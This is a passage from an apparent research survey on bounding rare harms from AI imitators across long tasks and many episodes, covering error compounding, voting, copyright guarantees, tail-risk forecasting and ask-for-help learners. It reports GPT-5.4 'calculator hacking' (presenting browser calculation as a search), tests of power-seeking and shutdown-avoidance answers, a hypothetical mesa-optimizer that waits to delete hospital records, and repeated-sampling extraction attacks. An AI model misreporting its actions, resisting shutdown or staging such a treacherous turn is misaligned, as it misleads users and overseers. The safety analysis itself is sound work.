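Here t is the task's length, s sets the scale, and κ describes how the failure rate changes over time. The rate is constant if κ = 1 and declines if κ is below 1. The estimates of κ were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The choice of curve matters most at high reliability, as the table shows for an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours.

| Required success rate | Longest task if κ = 1 | Longest task if κ = 0.6 |
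|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13 hours | 6 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 99.9% | 3.5 minutes | 3 seconds |

METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve and, as Ord notes, gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Data gathered around the 50% mark are therefore of very little use for estimating rates of one in a thousand, and even less for the far lower rates that matter for grave harms.

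The declining rate may also be an illusion. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve of success against task length can't show that the failure rate falls during a task, because differences between tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose an agent fails at a constant 1% per minute on half of all tasks and a constant 10% per minute on the other half. The average success rate falls by 5.5% over the first minute of task length, but only by about 1.5% between 30 and 31 minutes, because by then nearly all the successes come from the easier half.

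METR's repeated runs show large differences between tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every step carried the same small, independent risk, nearly all of these tasks would have had mixed results. Zhao used repeated runs of this kind to separate the two explanations and found no evidence that the failure rate declines within a task, and for several of the strongest models it appeared to rise. That conclusion holds only if the opening steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one, an assumption Zhao then tested.

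### Error rates that depend on length and on earlier errors

In Zhao's test, a model starts with a number and applies a list of multiplications and additions to it, reporting the result of each step. The 24-step version of each problem is the first half of the 48-step version. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the problem had 24 steps, and in 573 of 800 when it had 48. A second open model, gpt-oss-20b, was 31.5 percentage points less accurate on the first 48 steps when the problem had 96 steps rather than 48.

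For Qwen3-8B, most of the loss came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, though they added only 144 tokens. For gpt-oss-20b, the lists accounted for about half of the loss. When Qwen3-8B received the second half of a long problem as a new problem, starting from the correct middle value, its error rate fell to its rate on short problems. An error rate measured on short outputs can therefore be too low for long ones. T·e gives a reliable estimate of the total only if e is measured on outputs as long as those in deployment.

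Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found that a model's mistakes make later ones more likely. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group tested, had a less than 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. For a model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

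To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, the largest models were nearly perfect. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, and larger models were no more resistant. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest that it comes from training models to predict the likely continuation of a text. Someone who has got half of the last 20 sums wrong will probably get more wrong, so a model that imitates many writers well should predict further errors after a history like that.

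If harmful acts worked the same way, one harmful step would make the next more likely, because text that already contains harm is more likely to come from a harmful writer. The experiment doesn't test this. Self-conditioning doesn't affect the chance of the first departure, so the limit for a harm that can happen only once still grows linearly with length. But self-conditioning is a specific mechanism by which repeated harms could approach the quadratic growth of the older theorem.

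Qwen3 models that reason before answering didn't self-condition, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to succeed at the task instead of continuing the text in front of them, and the conversation no longer contained their earlier reasoning. If the first reason is right, the fix comes from training that moves a model away from imitation, and an inherited bound doesn't directly apply to a model trained that way. Reasoning also let models do much more in one turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, while DeepSeek-V3, answering without reasoning, could add no more than six.

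### Correcting errors by voting

Errors need not accumulate if the system removes them at every step. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* using the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does no extended reasoning, and made a separate call for every move. Each call included only the solution strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, so earlier mistakes couldn't build up in the context.

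For each move, the system kept sampling answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and the wrong answers all agree with each other, which is the worst case, then all s moves are right with probability

[1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]^(−s)

With an error rate of one in a thousand, taking a single answer per move would produce about 1,000 mistakes over the whole puzzle. Requiring a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of a perfect run, and requiring a lead of three gives 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and the system completed the puzzle without a mistake.

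The formula assumes that repeated samples fail independently, which was only partly true. The first two answers were both wrong on more moves than they would be if errors were independent, and one move needed 18 rounds. The system reduced such shared errors by discarding any answer that was badly formatted or ran past 750 tokens, since these often came from confused reasoning. Voting also has to happen at small steps, because two long outputs almost never match exactly. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting on final totals in their addition task helped only slightly.

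The puzzle has one correct move at every step, and the model received the strategy in advance, whereas an open-ended task offers many acceptable actions and often has no agreed division into steps. Voting also changes what the system imitates, because it favors the most common answer. If a person says "yes" 70% of the time and the model matches that exactly, requiring a three-vote lead raises the figure to 93%. The system is then further from the person than the model without voting, so a bound based on closeness to the person weakens even when voting improves the answers.

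Voting makes a harm less likely when the model causes it rarely and at random, but more likely when a particular input leads the model to cause it in most samples. If a model recommends a fatal dose at random in one sample out of 1,000, requiring a three-vote lead cuts the rate to about one in a billion, possibly below the human's own rate. But if an unusual patient record leads it to recommend that dose in nine samples out of ten, the same rule raises the rate for that patient to 99.9%.

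## What happens over many episodes

Even if an imitator rarely errs within one episode, an operator will run it through thousands of episodes. Let p be an upper limit on the probability of a given harm in one episode. Over M episodes, p gives a limit on both the expected number of harms and the chance that the harm occurs at all, but the second limit becomes vacuous much sooner as M grows.

### Expected harms and the chance of at least one

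Score an episode 1 if it contains the harm and 0 if it doesn't. The expected score is at most p, and expected values add up even when episodes influence one another, so

expected number of harms ≤ M·p

The chance of at least one harm can't exceed the expected number, because every run that contains any harm adds at least 1 to the count. Therefore

P(at least one harm) ≤ M·p

This is the union bound. If the episodes are independent and each has a probability of exactly p, the chance is

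1 − (1 − p)^M

The two expressions nearly agree while M·p is small. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, describe a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. They correctly expect an average of one harmful output a day, but their approximation also puts the daily chance of at least one at 100%. If the queries are independent, that chance is 63%, because some days have several harmful outputs and others have none.

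If episodes influence one another, the formula for independent episodes is still a valid upper limit, provided that the probability of harm in any episode never exceeds p, whatever happened earlier. Dependence can make harm less likely but more extensive. If an imitator has a one-in-a-million chance of a hidden defect that causes harm in every episode, the expected number of harms over 10,000 episodes is still 0.01, but the chance of any harm is one in a million.

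In the running example, one copy runs 10,000 episodes a year, each 1,000 tokens long. If the total variation distance is one in a million per token, the probability of a harm that the human never causes is at most 0.001 per episode.

| Episodes | Expected harms, at most | Chance of at least one, if p = 0.001 and episodes are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
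| 10,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

The union bound reaches 1 after 1,000 episodes, or about five weeks, so it cannot support a claim that the copy will go a year without causing the harm. An imitator that satisfies the bound could be almost certain to cause it in that time. The limit on the expected number of harms is still useful, since it is ten in 10,000 episodes. An operator might accept an average of ten careless disclosures a year, but not ten fatal errors. Keeping the chance of any harm in a year below 1% would require a p of about one in a million.

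A relative guarantee doesn't weaken in this way. If the harm rate in each episode is at most a fixed multiple of the human's, the expected number of harms over any number of episodes is at most the same multiple of the human's.

### Harms that span several episodes

These limits cover harms that happen inside one episode, but some harms take several. Suppose a caller obtains a customer's twelve-character password one character at a time, in twelve separate chats. If the harm event B contains only texts that reveal a whole password, none of the twelve chats belongs to B. The imitator can then have a harm probability of zero in every chat, which makes the union bound over all twelve zero as well, and still give away the password.

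To cover such a harm, the event must be defined over all M episodes, as if they were one long trajectory. The rules for combining tokens then apply to episodes. Total variation distances add up, so 0.001 per episode allows an extra probability of 0.012 over the twelve chats, and the limit for the whole year is vacuous. Ratios multiply, so an imitator within a factor of 2 of the human in each episode is within a factor of 4,096 over twelve episodes, and after 40 episodes the factor exceeds a trillion. A harm spanning 40 episodes that the human would cause with probability one in a trillion could therefore be certain with the imitator, although the same imitator can never cause a harm within one episode more than twice as often as the human. If the caller chooses each question based on earlier answers, these limits hold only when the per-episode figure applies to every possible question, not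 just the average one.

The human side of the comparison changes too. One employee who handled all twelve chats would probably notice what the caller was doing. An imitator with no memory of the earlier chats can't, so the bound effectively compares it with twelve employees who never talk to each other and who might also give away the password.

### A worked case from copyright

Researchers have studied this problem in detail for a different harm, in which a model reproduces a copyrighted work from its training data. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, compare the model with a "safe" model that never had access to the work, which plays the part of the demonstrator. They call a model k-near access-free if, for every prompt and every copyrighted work, no output is more than 2^k times as probable as it would be under the safe model. It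 follows that

P(copy | prompt) ≤ 2^k · P_safe(copy | prompt)

The bound caps max-divergence at k bits, so with k = 1 the model is at most twice as likely as the safe model to produce any given output. Vyas and colleagues expect the safe model's probability of copying a work to shrink exponentially with the work's length, since it could only copy the work by luck. Copying would then be very unlikely even with a large k.

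Ordinary training doesn't supply a multiplicative bound, but "On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models" describes a way to build one. The training data is split so that each work appears in only one half, and a model is trained on each half. A combined model then gives every output the smaller of the two models' probabilities, rescaled so that the total is 1. If the total variation distance between the two models is d, the combined model's probability for any output is at most 1/(1 − d) times either model's. If each model recites its own memorized text half the time and the two otherwise agree, the combined model never recites either text. The method works because a computer can calculate both models' probabilities for any output, which nobody can do for a human demonstrator.

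The guarantee covers one output from one prompt. Aloni Cohen (2026) proves in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that it doesn't prevent copying over many prompts. In the proof, the safe model ignores its prompt and returns k random bits, so its output doesn't depend on any work. The other model treats the prompt as a position in its training data and returns the k bits stored there. The safe model returns those same bits with probability 2^(−k) and the other model returns them with probability 1, so the ratio is exactly 2^k and the other model is k-near access-free. A user who asks for one position after another recovers all L bits of the training data in about L/k prompts.

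Each answer satisfies the guarantee, but the bound weakens as prompts accumulate. Random bits would match the whole L-bit dataset with probability 2^(−L), and over M prompts the guarantee allows that probability to grow by a factor of 2^(kM). When M reaches L/k, the product is 1, so the bound no longer limits the chance of reproducing the dataset.

Making k smaller than 1 slows the leak but does not prevent it. The model can answer each prompt with one bit that is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and the user can repeat the prompt and take the majority answer. At k = 0.1 the bit is right 53.6% of the time, and about 4,500 repetitions per bit are enough to recover a 1,000-bit text with 99% probability.

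This proof shows that the single-prompt definition alone does not imply a guarantee for many prompts, though the model in it is artificial and Aloni Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful in practice. When k varies with the prompt, as it does in the method of combining two models, even a single prompt that describes only a work's ideas can make a model return the work word for word.

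Aloni Cohen also describes a guarantee that holds under repeated use. Differentially private training limits how much one item in the training data can change the probability of producing any particular model. Anything a user then does with the model, over any number of prompts, only processes that model further, so the same factor e^ε (plus a small exception δ) covers the whole interaction. M no longer multiplies the exponent, and it matters only because someone who writes a thousand stories is more likely than someone who writes one to produce a story that resembles a protected one by accident.

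This protection requires that no copyrighted work's expression appears in more than one training item, which Aloni Cohen considers hopeless for a dataset large enough to pretrain a large model. It also compares the model with one trained without a particular work. For other harms, this comparison would limit how much a single dangerous document could influence the model, but not how much the model differs from a human.

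### When episodes differ

So far every episode has had the same limit p, but a request for a recipe and a request for a nerve agent carry very different risks. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a sampled answer to it shows a certain behavior. If a model answers n queries once each, the chance that the behavior appears at least once is

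1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_n)

where p_i is the elicitation probability of query i.

If the queries are random draws from one large population, the chance of producing the harm at least once in a given number of queries depends only on the average elicitation probability. At an average of one in 100,000, a deployment of 100,000 queries has a 63% chance of producing the harm, however unevenly the risk is spread. The spread does matter for testing. A developer can find a small risk that every query shares equally by sampling any query often enough, but if one query in 100,000 always produces the harm and the rest never do, a test of 1,000 queries will miss it 99% of the time.

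Jones and colleagues found that the largest elicitation probabilities among n queries grow predictably with n. They convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest scores from a small evaluation. They fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, then extend the line to forecast the largest probability in a much larger set of queries.

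Every tenfold increase in the number of queries, n, multiplies −log p by the same factor, where p is the elicitation probability of the worst query. Suppose p is 10⁻⁸ for the worst query in 100 and 10⁻⁶ for the worst in 1,000. The exponent shrinks from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75. Applying that factor again gives 4.5 for 10,000 queries and 3.4 for 100,000, so the worst query in 100,000 would produce the harm about four times in 10,000 attempts. A behavior that a developer would practically never see in testing could therefore appear in deployment.

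To test the method, the researchers had a model write up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They then calculated the probability that each of four Claude models would answer a query with one specific harmful sentence. This takes a single calculation per query and no sampling, so it can measure extremely small probabilities, but it leaves out every other way of wording the same instructions. They used 100 to 1,000 evaluation queries to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

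Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50, so the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by a typical factor of at least 3,000. Many of those misses probably involved probabilities too small to matter in practice, since the average absolute error was below 0.02. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of a factor of 250, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

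They also forecast the chance that the harmful sentence would appear at least once in up to 500,000 queries. Forecasts made from 1,000 evaluation queries were off by a factor of 20 on average. The chance could be high even when no single query was likely to elicit the sentence, because the small risks added up.

Another experiment tested for misaligned answers rather than misuse. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different system prompts, such as instructions to act as a sales or medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average. However, a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does in open-ended work.

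These results are estimates of how a model is likely to behave, not limits it can't exceed. The test and deployment queries came from the same source, and no simulated attacker adapted to the model's answers. The forecasts also depend on which ten queries happen to score highest. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, which would cover the 10,000 episodes that one copy runs in a year. Going from 1,000 test queries to the 10⁹ episodes of the whole deployment would require extrapolating by six.

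*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) gives a way to estimate the probabilities of individual rare events, which could serve as inputs to these forecasts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes training agents so that their worst cases are easier to forecast. The method splits the training tasks into a small set for fitting the forecast and a large set that simulates deployment. Easier forecasts would help an operator decide whether to deploy an agent, even if the agent were no safer.

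### Forecasts checked against real use

A developer can also replay real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with earlier OpenAI models, removed the last answer and had a new model write a replacement. An automated grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehavior. After release, the researchers ran the same grader on real conversations and compared the rates. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5-series models. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their main predictions before looking at the real rates.

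OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the predictions had a median error of a factor of 1.5. For types of disallowed content whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for tests with deliberately difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that each rate would match the previous model's. Part of the accuracy therefore came from rates that hardly changed.

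The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2. Over 10,000 independent answers, the chance of seeing no cases is 84% at the predicted rate and 3% at the actual rate. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated and real environments. Without those differences, the largest error in any category would have been about a factor of 2.5.

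They also found that the rate of a behavior often varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. A fixed imitator therefore doesn't have a single p, and a rate measured in March may be wrong for September. The expected number of harms is the sum of the probabilities of harm in all its episodes.

The simulation can't reliably measure behaviors rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, as OpenAI acknowledges, so both harms in the running example are too rare for it. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) addresses this gap by approaching severe behavior in stages, each with a higher severity threshold.

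### Repeated attempts by the same user

A limit that averages over all queries doesn't protect against a user who chooses one query and keeps sending it. Suppose one query in 10,000 has an elicitation probability of 1% and the rest have a probability of zero. The average is one in a million, the rate of the minor harm, and 10,000 randomly chosen episodes have a 1% chance of producing any harm. A user who finds the bad query and sends it 300 times has a 95% chance of producing harm at least once.

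Angell and colleagues measured the effect of repeated sampling on five openly available models trained to refuse harmful requests. They gave the models 313 such requests, without any tricks to get around the refusals, and compared each model's single most predictable answer with 10,000 randomly sampled answers to the same request.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 attempts |
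|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another model judged which answers were harmful, and its mistakes matter at this scale. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer even if none did. The much lower figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that such mistakes were rarer, at least for that model's answers. All five models are small by current standards, so the percentages may not apply to the strongest models.

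To avoid taking 10,000 samples for every query, Angell and colleagues altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common. They sampled from the altered model and weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This gave similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also found that rewording a request, without trying to defeat the model's safeguards, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A persistent user can therefore look for a wording that makes a harmful answer more likely, as well as repeat the same one.

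Users can also keep only the output that suits them. Aloni Cohen describes an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi in which a program repeatedly prompted an image generator with copyright protection and kept the image closest to a chosen work. This raised the rate of infringing images from 0.40% for a single attempt to 13.64%, about what 37 independent attempts would give. The attackers tested a modified version of Vyas and colleagues' protection, but Cohen still considers the results strong evidence of its weaknesses.

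Choosing the best of r independent answers to one query raises the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of r, just as a quantilizer raises it by at most a factor of 1/q. A per-episode limit can therefore withstand repeated attempts if it holds for every query and is much smaller than 1/r. An operator can keep r low by counting refused requests per account and blocking the account after a few. This would also restore some of the memory that an employee would have but an imitator loses at the start of every episode.

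## Imitators that keep asking the human

The limits for repeated episodes assume that every episode starts afresh and that the imitator has finished learning before anyone deploys it. Neither assumption holds for an agent that looks after one company's clients for years, because lost clients don't come back and the situations in its third year may look nothing like its training data. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* instead treats everything the imitator does as one trajectory of t steps that never restarts. Its pessimistic imitator begins with no recordings, but it can ask the human to choose the action at any step.

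### How the imitator decides when to ask

The imitator keeps a list of models of the human. Each model gives a probability to every action in every situation, and each starts with some positive weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The imitator then repeats four operations:

1. Whenever the human answers a question, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to that answer, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The imitator's own actions don't count as evidence about the human.
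2. It ranks the models by weight and forms a top set. A model belongs if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. The developer chooses α, a number between 0 and 1, and the top set never holds more than 1/α models.
3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it.
4. If the models disagree, these lowest probabilities add up to less than 1. With the leftover probability, θ, it asks the human to act instead.

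Suppose the top set contains two models of a human who answers only "yes" or "no". The first predicts "yes" 70% of the time and the second predicts it 60% of the time. The imitator says "yes" 60% of the time, says "no" 30% of the time, and asks the human in the remaining 10% of cases. If the first model is correct, the human answers "no" in 30% of those cases, so the total rate of "no" is 33%, which is 1.1 times the human's own rate.

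The same reasoning works for any action. As long as the true model is in the top set, the imitator's own probability is at most the human's, and the human's answers add another θ times the human's probability:

Q(action | history) ≤ (1 + θ) · P(action | history)

This is a multiplicative bound on each step, which ordinary training doesn't supply, and the factor approaches 1 as questions become rare.

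*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the researchers' announcement of the work, presents the method as a way to limit what a mesa-optimizer, a learned process that pursues a goal of its own, could accomplish. For example, a false model might predict the human perfectly until there is a chance to delete a hospital's records, and then predict deletion with certainty. The true model gives deletion almost no probability and the false model gives every other action none, so the lower of the two probabilities is close to zero for every action, and the imitator almost certainly asks the human. The human declines to delete anything, and the false model loses its weight. An ordinary Bayesian imitator would delete the records with a probability about equal to the false model's weight.

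### What the five theorems guarantee

Let w be the weight that the true model has at the start. The first theorem limits the questions. Added up over an endless life, the expected value of θ³ is at most

s = |A| · (24/w + 12) / α³

where |A| is the number of possible actions. The cube appears because the proof limits the square of the disagreement at steps where the imitator sees the human's answer, and it sees that answer only with probability θ. The imitator may go on asking forever, but its questions have to thin out. It follows that the expected number of questions in t steps is at most s^(1/3) · t^(2/3), so the limit on the share of steps with a question falls as t grows.

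The second theorem shows that the true model stays in the top set at every step with probability at least 1 − α/w. The reciprocal of the model's weight starts at 1/w, and the human's answers cannot raise its expected value, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α/w. Cohen and colleagues advise setting α a few orders of magnitude below w.

The other three theorems apply only while the true model stays in the top set. Theorem 3 shows that the imitator's action probabilities converge to the human's. Theorem 4 limits KL(Q‖P), the more protective direction of the divergence, to roughly a constant times t^(2/3) over a lifetime of t steps. Doubling the length raises this limit by only about 59%, whereas it would double the total divergence if the gap per token were fixed. The limit grows more slowly because the imitator keeps learning, which shrinks its average gap per step.

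Theorem 5 is an inherited harm bound. Let x be the probability that the imitator's first t steps contain the harm B while the true model stays in the top set. The proof gives

x ≤ P(B) · exp((s·t²/x)^(1/3))

and the published theorem solves this for x, with a small approximation. The x on the right makes the bound much weaker. Theorem 1 limits questions only on average, and a rare harm might happen precisely in those lives where the imitator asks far more than usual. The limit on x therefore shrinks only about as fast as the inverse cube of ln(1/P(B)).

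Theorems 4 and 5 also assume that the world responds to an action in the same way whether the human or the imitator chose it. A client who cancels on learning that a machine wrote the emails would violate that assumption.

### Putting numbers into the harm bound

Take two possible actions, w = 0.1 and α = 0.01. These are generous values, since the true model starts with a tenth of all the weight. Then s is about 5 × 10⁸, and the limit on x falls below 1 only if

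ln(1/P(B)) > (s·t²)^(1/3) ≈ 796 · t^(2/3)

Over 1,000 steps the right side is about 79,600, so the theorem rules nothing out unless the human's probability of causing the harm is below about 10^(−34,600). Limiting the imitator to one harm in a million lives would require the human's probability to be below about 10^(−3,500,000). Nobody could show that a possible harm has a probability that low.

A much cruder argument gives a better bound over this length. Since θ never exceeds 1, each step multiplies the human's probability by at most 2, so t steps multiply it by at most 2^t.

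| Steps | Theorem 5 limits the harm only if P(B) is below | The factor 2^t limits it only if P(B) is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^(−346) | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 10^(−34,600) | 10^(−301) |
| 1 million | 10^(−3.5 million) | 10^(−301,000) |
| 1 billion | 10^(−346 million) | 10^(−301 million) |
| 1 trillion | 10^(−35 billion) | 10^(−301 billion) |

Growth of t^(2/3) instead of t starts to help only after about 1.5 billion steps. Even the crude factor overstates the risk, because an imitator with θ = 1 leaves every decision to the human and is therefore exactly as safe as the human.

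Both columns start from the human's total probability of causing the harm over a whole life. An assumption about single steps gives a much lower limit. Suppose a single action can cause the harm, and the human takes such an action with probability at most p at any step, whatever has happened before. While the true model is in the top set, the imitator's probability is at most 2p at each step, so over t steps it is at most 2tp. If p is one in a trillion, the limit over 1,000 steps is two in a billion. The assumption is demanding because it must hold even in situations no human has ever been in, and it doesn't cover harms that build up from many innocent-looking actions. But it is closer to what people usually mean when they call someone careful.

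Neither calculation covers lives in which the true model drops out of the top set. That can happen with probability up to α/w, which is 10% here. This term is added once for the whole life, so it doesn't grow with t, but it has to be small compared with the harm. Reducing it to one in a trillion would take an α of 10⁻¹³. The limit on questions would then let the imitator ask a question at every step for the first 5 × 10⁴¹ steps.

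### A simulated travel agency

Cohen and colleagues also ran the imitator on a toy problem small enough to compute exactly. An employee of a travel agency picks restaurants for three clients. For each recommendation she makes four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. She says "yes" with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1 for each client and choice, which gives 3¹², or about half a million, possible models of her. A client quits once the evidence is more than 100 to 1 that the recommendations come from the wrong probabilities, so a client who always wants a Michelin star quits after one recommendation without one.

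With α set to 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked an average of about 487 questions per run of 32,768 steps, and no client quit in any of the 20 runs. A client needed a restaurant at only about 12,300 of the steps in a run, and the imitator asked at about 4% of those.

If all the models start with equal weight, Theorem 1 allows about 6 × 10¹⁹ questions in a run of this length. That limit is extremely loose, and the harm bound that depends on it may be too. However, the experiment is weak evidence about rare harms, because twenty runs without a loss are compatible with losing a client in as many as 14% of runs. The list of models was also constructed to include the true one.

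### What stands in the way of using it

Cohen and colleagues assume that the true model is on the list, which is unlikely outside a toy problem. They call this assumption infeasible in many contexts, and name it and the choice of α as main weaknesses. They think it plausible that an imitator would inherit low rates of harm from the best approximation on the list, but haven't proved it. Choosing α requires an estimate of w, which depends entirely on the starting weights, so they can't offer general guidance on estimating it.

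For a model of realistic complexity, w would be tiny. If every extra bit in a model's description halves its starting weight, a 1,000-bit description gives a w of about 10^(−301), and α has to be smaller still. With α set in proportion to w, the constant s grows with the fourth power of 1/w, whereas the errors of ordinary Bayesian prediction typically grow with the logarithm of 1/w. The researchers don't know whether a better proof could improve on this. Asking many questions at the beginning can help, since the true model's weight nearly doubles whenever an answer rules out half of its rivals. It helps very little if each rival differs from the human at only one moment, because the answers then eliminate rivals one at a time.

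There is also no practical way to compute the imitator, since it has to consult every model in the top set at every step. An obvious substitute is an ensemble of a few separately trained networks that asks the human when the networks disagree. In their later work on reinforcement learning, Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse an ensemble where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every relevant way the human might behave. If all the networks make the same wrong guess about an unfamiliar situation, they agree, so the ensemble doesn't ask the human.

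A faithful approximation of this cautious imitator would also be useful as a base policy. Cohen and colleagues prove that if the true model stays in the top set, any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is within the same budget of the human. They found that ordinary base policies lack this guarantee. The optimizer must be free to decline to act, since there may be no complete policy within the budget. They list the continuing need for human help as a possible drawback.

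### Why the total risk has to vanish

Another line of work relies on similarity between situations instead of a Bayesian list of models. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) score each step by the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The product of the scores is the probability of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps. The learner never sees the scores, only the human's choice when it asks for help. Its regret is the human's probability of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps minus its own.

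Most theory of learning over time requires only that the average regret per step go to zero. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), for example, a learner incurs a penalty for each answer it requests from an expert and learns to correct those answers. Its total regret grows roughly as √T, where T is the number of steps, so over a million steps it is on the order of 1,000 units, or 0.001 per step. This is a good result if each unit is a slightly worse answer, but if each unit is a fatal error, it means on the order of 1,000 fatal errors. When errors are catastrophic, the total regret has to go to zero, not just the average.

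In general, no learner can avoid catastrophe without constant supervision. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which the learner asks a question goes to zero, there are problems where the human is perfectly safe but the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. In their example, each situation is a number between 0 and 1. They divide that range into many small sections, each with its own safe action, so the learner can't use an answer about one section to work out what is safe in the next.

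Suppose a learner takes a million steps, divided into 10,000 sections, and can ask 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections never get a question, and in those the learner can only guess, so it is wrong about half the time. Suppose also that a wrong action carries an average risk of harm of one in 40,000. The learner's average risk per step is then only about one in 90,000, but the risks add up to about 11 over the million steps, and its chance of completing them all without harm is roughly one in 77,000.

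The result is different if the set of policies the human might be following is simple enough to learn in the standard setting, where no mistake is catastrophic. For such sets, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose total regret and share of steps spent asking the human both go to zero as T grows. It mostly follows a standard learning method that makes few mistakes, but it asks whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one where the human chose the action it is about to take.

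The proof multiplies the number of mistakes by the damage each can do. If one number describes a situation and we ignore constants and logarithms, a learner built for a million steps asks the human about 100,000 questions and makes about 100 mistakes. Each mistake carries a risk of about one in 10,000, so the total excess risk is about 1%. A learner built for a billion steps makes about 1,000 mistakes, but it has a stricter standard for what counts as familiar, so each mistake carries a risk of about one in a million and the total is about 0.1%. The total risk falls only when developers design the learner for a longer life, and never while a given learner is running.

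The guarantee depends on an assumption called local generalization, that the human's choice in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Without it, even one mistake could be fatal, and the guarantee is impossible even for some sets of policies that are learnable in the ordinary sense. Two computer commands can differ by a single character and have completely different effects, and for such cases the researchers say that similarity should reflect what matters about a situation. For example, if the risk of cancer jumped for any spot on an X-ray over 3 mm, then spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm would not count as similar. This is reasonable, but much of the difficulty then lies in measuring similarity.

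The guarantee is also additive. An excess risk of 0.1% over a billion steps is impressive for a learner that starts with nothing, but it is a billion times a human rate of one in a trillion.

### Actions that change what comes next

The 2024 result compares the learner and the human on the same sequence of situations. A learner that has already caused irreversible damage can do well on this comparison, because every action may then be equally useless, so it makes no further mistakes. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) compares the total reward the learner and the human collect when each faces the consequences of their own actions. If the first action leads permanently to a good or bad state, a learner that chooses wrongly falls further behind the human at every later step.

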